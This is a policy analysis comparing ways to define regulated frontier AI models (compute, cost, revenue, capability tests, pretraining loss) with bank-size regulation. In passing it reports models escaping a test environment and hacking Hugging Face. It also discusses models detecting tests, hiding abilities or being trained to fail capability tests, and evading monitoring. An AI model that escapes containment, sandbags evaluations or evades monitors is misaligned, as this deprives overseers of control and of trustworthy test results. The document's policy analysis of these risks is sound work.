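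Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review that April. He listed management's failure to handle basic risks as the first cause. He also criticised supervisors for being slow to see how vulnerable the bank had become and slow to make it fix the problems they found. The bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr blamed the lighter rules that followed the 2018 law as well, and a change in supervisory policy that had made staff less assertive.

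The review estimated that, under the earlier rules' full liquidity standard, the company would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The earlier rules would also have subjected it to the Federal Reserve's own stress tests before 2024, when its first was due.

That is fair evidence that the higher threshold mattered, but it doesn't show that the old one would have saved the bank. The 2022 stress tests assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so a bank endangered by rising rates might have passed. Stricter rules might have forced the bank to hold more cash and revealed its losses earlier, but supervisors would still have had to act on what they saw.

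The extra indicators did not capture the danger either. They measured funding from financial markets and cross-border business, while this bank was vulnerable because its depositors were uninsured, knew one another and could all withdraw their money at once. Two other banks failed in the same panic, Signature Bank two days later and First Republic in May. Neither belonged to a holding company, so the Act's threshold would not have covered them directly at any level.

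Size thresholds have also had successes. The capital of the largest American banks, as a share of their risk-adjusted assets, more than doubled between early 2009 and the end of 2017, partly because of stress tests. Those banks kept lending through the 2020 pandemic, with a lot of help from the government. In March 2023 depositors moved money into the largest banks, which suggests that customers thought the most closely supervised institutions were the safest, or at least the most likely to be rescued. Total assets are also quick to check, and the Dodd-Frank rules averaged them over four quarters, which made it harder for a firm to drop below the threshold for a single reporting date.

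### How banks behave near a line

Banks respond to regulatory size thresholds. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson found in a 2018 study that, after the Dodd-Frank Act passed, banks just below its $10 billion and $50 billion asset thresholds tended to grow more slowly and charge more for loans than other banks. These banks were apparently willing to give up some business to avoid the cost of crossing a threshold.

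Regulators have tried to make this harder for the largest global banks by scoring them on more than size. The Basel Committee, which coordinates bank rules between countries, calculates each bank's score from five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. Banks with higher scores are placed in higher bands, which require more capital.

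Banks also adjusted to the score. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank compared balance sheets at the end of the year, when regulators took most of the readings, with those in other quarters. They found that large banks cut back several of the measured activities at year-end and expanded them again afterwards. The effect was stronger for banks that had more to gain from a lower score and for those that could change their balance sheets more easily. Economists at the Federal Reserve found a similar pattern in the United States, where banks reduced their derivatives contracts in the fourth quarter. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures.

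A developer can't copy the year-end trick, because training compute is a running total that can't go down. But it could stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or move work into a category that the law doesn't count. Economists can detect such behaviour in banks because banks publish detailed accounts every quarter. Outsiders would struggle to detect developers bunching just below 10^26 FLOP, because outside estimates of training compute are too rough.

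Of the three economic cases, the bank-size threshold is the most similar to a compute threshold. Both use size to identify danger, so both miss things that are small but dangerous. A compute threshold would miss the drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents, for example. Bank regulators can test their indicators against hundreds of bank failures since 2008, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

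The Federal Reserve could also have applied tougher standards to Silicon Valley Bank's parent under the 2018 law, because the company had more than $100 billion in assets, but it chose a lighter set of rules. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. That power will catch a dangerous small model only if officials monitor models that the threshold allows them to ignore.

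## Updating compute thresholds and the measures proposed in their place

The EU and California both expected their compute thresholds to go out of date, and their laws include ways to revise them. The European Commission can change the EU threshold. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

### Revising the EU's threshold

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object. Under the Act, the Commission is meant to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise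 it, because more developers can afford a run of any given size. The Commission can move the threshold in either direction and add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could introduce a test score or a limit on pretraining loss without a new law.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank article from late August 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

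The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, including the size and quality of the training data, how autonomously the model works, which tools it can use and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that deserves attention, which helps because developers below the threshold don't have to notify anyone. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

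When a developer notifies the Commission that its model is above the threshold, it can argue that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 has a good case if the model is about as capable as GPT-4. Each successful argument exempts one model, whereas a higher threshold would exempt every model of that size at once. If Kumar and Manning are right that more than 100 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, the Commission could have to review many such arguments.

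### California's yearly review

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, according to California State Assembly committee staff, and told the state's Department of Technology to send them recommendations instead. Changing the 10^26 threshold therefore takes a new bill.

The California Department of Technology has to advise on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The state's listing for the report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a first deadline of 1 January 2027 and annual deadlines after that, and shows no filing date.

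The law also gives the department criteria for a good definition. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a person should ideally be able to tell before training a model whether the law will cover it. The test should be simple, and people other than the developer should be able to verify the result. These criteria favour California's existing compute and revenue tests, because a company knows its planned compute and last year's revenue before it starts a training run but doesn't know what the model will be able to do.

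Governor Newsom's office has been working on larger changes. In November 2026 it announced recommendations for mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and emergency shutdown orders (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would need a measure of how much AI contributes to AI research, which training compute can't provide.

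The pressure for change came largely from an incident in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The law would then cover more of a model's life, which changing the compute threshold would not achieve.

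The Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53 treats which companies to cover as one of several decisions still to be made. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. If that is the purpose, covering a harmless model gives a company some extra paperwork, while leaving out a dangerous one also deprives the state of information it would need to write a better rule. That is an argument for setting the threshold low while the duties are light. Singer and colleagues also want California to get enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to evaluate models.

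### Definitions that move with the frontier

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, define frontier models. The definition would depend on capabilities related to catastrophic risk, and the government would update it regularly in consultation with companies. The think tank repeats the common argument that a fixed compute threshold produces false alarms and misses, and adds that developers can make a capable small model by trimming or compressing a large one.

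New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition, so if only one state revises it, a developer will have to work with more than one definition. A federal definition would avoid this.

The proposal aims to keep the category small and to cover the models whose abilities are dangerous, but these aims may conflict. Suppose ten models could help an amateur make a biological weapon today, and 200 could in two years. A definition that followed the frontier would drop most of the 200 because newer models had overtaken them, although each would be as dangerous as the original ten. A definition based on the dangerous ability would cover all 200, so the category would no longer be small. American export officials faced the same choice with supercomputers and kept raising the limit.

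A frontier-relative rule is also hard to follow in advance. Kumar and Manning's version sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, so a developer could not know the threshold unless its rivals disclosed the size of their largest runs.

### Training cost

Training cost is compute multiplied by a price, so a threshold based on cost has to specify which price to use. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. A developer that negotiated a price of $1.40 would pay about $97 million for the same run and fall below a $100 million threshold. SB 1047 addressed this by using average market prices for cloud computing, which also provided a way to calculate costs for developers that own their chips.

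Auditors can check a cost more easily than a count of operations, because invoices and accounts already exist. A cost figure could also include spending that a compute total leaves out, such as buying data or paying experts to write training problems, although the American bills have counted only computing costs.

Cost thresholds have lost support in the states. New York's RAISE Act originally included a threshold of $100 million in computing cost, but the March 2026 amendments removed it, along with the provision on distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress still uses a cost threshold.

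A cost threshold misses the same cheap but capable models that a compute threshold misses, and it misses more of them each year as chips improve. It does help with the complaint that compute thresholds eventually apply to universities and small companies, because a $100 million run will be expensive in any year.

### Revenue and research spending

Entity-based rules apply to companies instead of models. SB 53 bases its heavier duties on a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of its affiliates, according to the National Law Review. A company therefore can't avoid the duties by training its models in a subsidiary. But a start-up that passes $500 million in revenue in the middle of 2026 would not face them until 2027, and at the recent rate of growth the largest training runs would more than double in those six months.

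Entity-based rules, which regulate the company, can cover unreleased and small models without anyone counting the FLOP used to train each one. The theft of model weights, poor testing and weak monitoring are failures of a company's security and management, and they can involve any of its models. The models that broke out in the July incident, for example, were still in testing.

SB 53 only partly moves away from compute thresholds, because a company's revenue matters only if it has a model above 10^26 operations. A developer with $2 billion in revenue whose models each took 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the law. This case is realistic, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26.

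Revenue by itself is a poor guide to danger because it is high for some companies that do little AI research and can be low for a laboratory funded by investors. Research spending is closer to what regulators care about, since it includes the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that a final training total can leave out. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used both revenue and research spending, and its middle level required at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Deciding what counts as AI development is difficult. Companies report research and development in their accounts, but the engineers who improve a chatbot may also improve the model behind it, and a company near the threshold would prefer to classify their work as product support.

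A threshold of $1 billion also leaves out followers, who can copy published methods or train on a leader's outputs for a fraction of the original cost. It misses anyone who steals a model too, since they spent nothing on developing it. The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need another law.

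### Capability tests

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, naming abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and contagious pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, compared the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found that capabilities are more directly linked to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they understand how aircraft fail and have records of many flights, but AI regulators have no such records.

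The Forum also describes thresholds based on outcomes. A developer lists outcomes it would find intolerable, works out how someone could use a model to cause them, and tests whether its model would make that possible when nothing else would. As models gain new abilities, the list can stay the same and only the tests need to change.

One way to test a model is to simulate a threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes giving novices a harmless stand-in for the main steps of a biological attack, with only some of them using the model. The difference in success rates measures the model's contribution. These trials are expensive, so they tend to be small, which makes their results uncertain. Suppose three of 20 people succeed without the model and six of another 20 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but if the model made no difference, chance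 would still produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour more than one time in five.

A test result also depends on the tools, time and effort that testers give the model, so a low score may only reflect poor testing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected of them. The problem may be getting worse for the abilities of most concern. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities models need to speed up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

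A general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to put into a rule than a dozen separate tests, but its scale is partly a matter of choice. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a forum post, compares it with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The post adds that people write new tests in response to what current models can do, so two measures that both show faster progress may share a flaw rather than confirm each other.

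The index also has more than one version. Anthropic took Epoch AI's method and added its own unpublished tests, and the two versions overlap so little that their scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and 147 on the public one, so a law with a threshold of 148 would cover o3 under the first but not the second.

Outsiders can verify a test score if the developer gives them access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. California is preparing for this with one new law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and another that creates a register of AI auditors. But a model can't be tested until it exists, which is too late for rules about protecting its weights during training.

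### Pachocki's common limits

Before November 2026, pretraining loss was a research measure that developers rarely published. When Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on 22 November, he also proposed using such figures to slow AI development. He suggested that developers agree on a series of "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit to staying within each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches an agreed milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

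He reasoned that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better text prediction, whether people or AI systems make the improvements. He expected further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He also expected models to get better at noticing when they were being tested, which would make tests less reliable just as they became more important.

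That range would give developers little time to react. According to the line that Cotra and Denain fitted, OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, it would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks. At the rate before February, the same drop would have taken about 11 months.

Unlike training compute, loss reflects better data and algorithms, because a developer that improves either gets a lower loss from the same number of operations. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thought loss was much better than compute alone for this purpose, since efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. Developers can also forecast the loss of a large run from small ones and watch it fall during training, so they could stop a run before it crossed a limit, which isn't possible with a test that needs a finished model.

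Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the company's most important publication in a while and said he hoped the field would agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who analysed the figures, called perplexity a natural metric for setting those limits.

### Comparing loss between companies

A common limit on loss has to mean the same thing at every company, but so far it doesn't, because loss is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,250 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.80. If the other's splits it into 1,500, its model's loss per token is 0.67, which crosses a limit of 0.70 even though the model is no better.

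In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that doesn't adjust for this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any threshold. OpenAI employees answered that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right about the arithmetic, since dividing total loss by the number of characters gives the same result for both models in the example. Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company proposing a shared rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

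Choosing the text is a harder problem. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and Anthropic used its own data. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A shared text would solve this only if it stayed secret. Once public, it would end up in training data, and models would predict it well because they had already seen it. So someone independent would have to keep the text and run every company's unreleased base models on it. Even a secret text would favour companies whose training data resembled it.

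### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) lists them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss does not measure progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score on Anthropic's index, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

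A developer could also easily make its model's loss look worse. Kaplan thinks changes to the training method could raise the loss without making the model any weaker. Ivanov's hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z is an extreme case, because its loss is infinite.

The last drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica, drawing on the same post, adds that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

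The evidence for the first drawback is strong, since it comes from OpenAI's own loss figures and the scores of released models. If METR's hypothesis is right, and models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, a loss limit would miss models that make unusually good use of long reasoning. An index of test scores would also understate a large improvement in the base model until somebody learned to use it.

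Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, agreed with Kaplan's second point and thought a company could easily raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thought loss was harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotaged its results on a particular text. Both can be right, depending on whether companies want to cheat. Pachocki's limits would be voluntary, so a company that wanted to evade them could also decline to join. If a law imposed them, companies would have a much stronger incentive to cheat, and they could also cheat on capability tests by training their models to give wrong answers.

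### Anthropic's proposal and other ways to limit progress

Besides loss, Kaplan proposed tracking the finished model's overall capability on a scale such as the Epoch index, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors embedded in each company would check the results on models that outsiders can't use.

These measures would work alongside Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set time after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. According to Faisal, Anthropic had already delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by six weeks in late November, citing concern about self-improvement.

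Each company's proposal suits it fairly well. Anthropic would reach the limit first under OpenAI's unit if the unit were not adjusted, and Anthropic maintains a version of the capability scale it prefers. These interests are a good reason to have someone else run the measurements, whichever ones the companies adopt.

Stein-Perlman objected to limiting models at all, because a company that stops at a loss limit can keep discovering better algorithms. When the limit was lifted, that company could leap ahead, and so could anyone who had stolen its discoveries. He would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define what such a cap should cover.

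Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capabilities work. Restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially, the restriction must still do so if companies relabel their work to get around the definition, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on what counts. Treating everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three, but it would also restrict safety research and customers' use of models. They therefore exclude some of that work and count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They ignore activities that use little compute.

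That last choice has a drawback. Patel and Han used small experiments to find that better training text brought most of the recent efficiency gains. If small experiments are enough to find large improvements, a cap on heavy computing would slow progress less than intended.

### How each measure could fail

The debt ratio failed because the estimate behind it contained an error. The money supply failed because the relationship that made it useful broke down when policymakers tried to control it, and bank size failed because the threshold didn't capture the danger. Each of the measures proposed for AI is vulnerable to all three problems, to different degrees.

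| Measure | Error in the figure | How it could break under control | Danger it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Small in the developer's records, large in outside estimates | Developers shift work to stages the law doesn't count | Efficient, distilled or specialised models |
| Training cost | Depends on the price used for computing | Prices fall, or developers negotiate discounts | The same models, and more of them each year |
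| Revenue | Small, because auditors check it | Companies delay income or stay just below the line | Well-funded laboratories with few customers |
| Research spending | Depends on what counts as AI development | Companies relabel research as product work | Followers and thieves |
| Capability tests | Large, because results depend on the testers' effort | Developers train for the tests, or models hide abilities | Abilities nobody thought to test |
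| Pretraining loss | Small for one company, large between companies | Developers raise the loss on purpose or rely on reinforcement learning | Abilities gained after pretraining |

Revenue is the most accurate of these figures but among the least informative about danger. Capability tests are the hardest to get right, though they come closest to measuring what regulators want to know.

Laws can combine measures, and which models they cover depends heavily on whether the measures are joined with "and" or "or". SB 1047 joined its compute and cost thresholds with "and". With a loss limit of 0.89 and a score limit of 145 on Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 crosses only the loss limit and o3 only the score limit. Joining these limits with "and" would cover neither model, while joining them with "or" would cover both.
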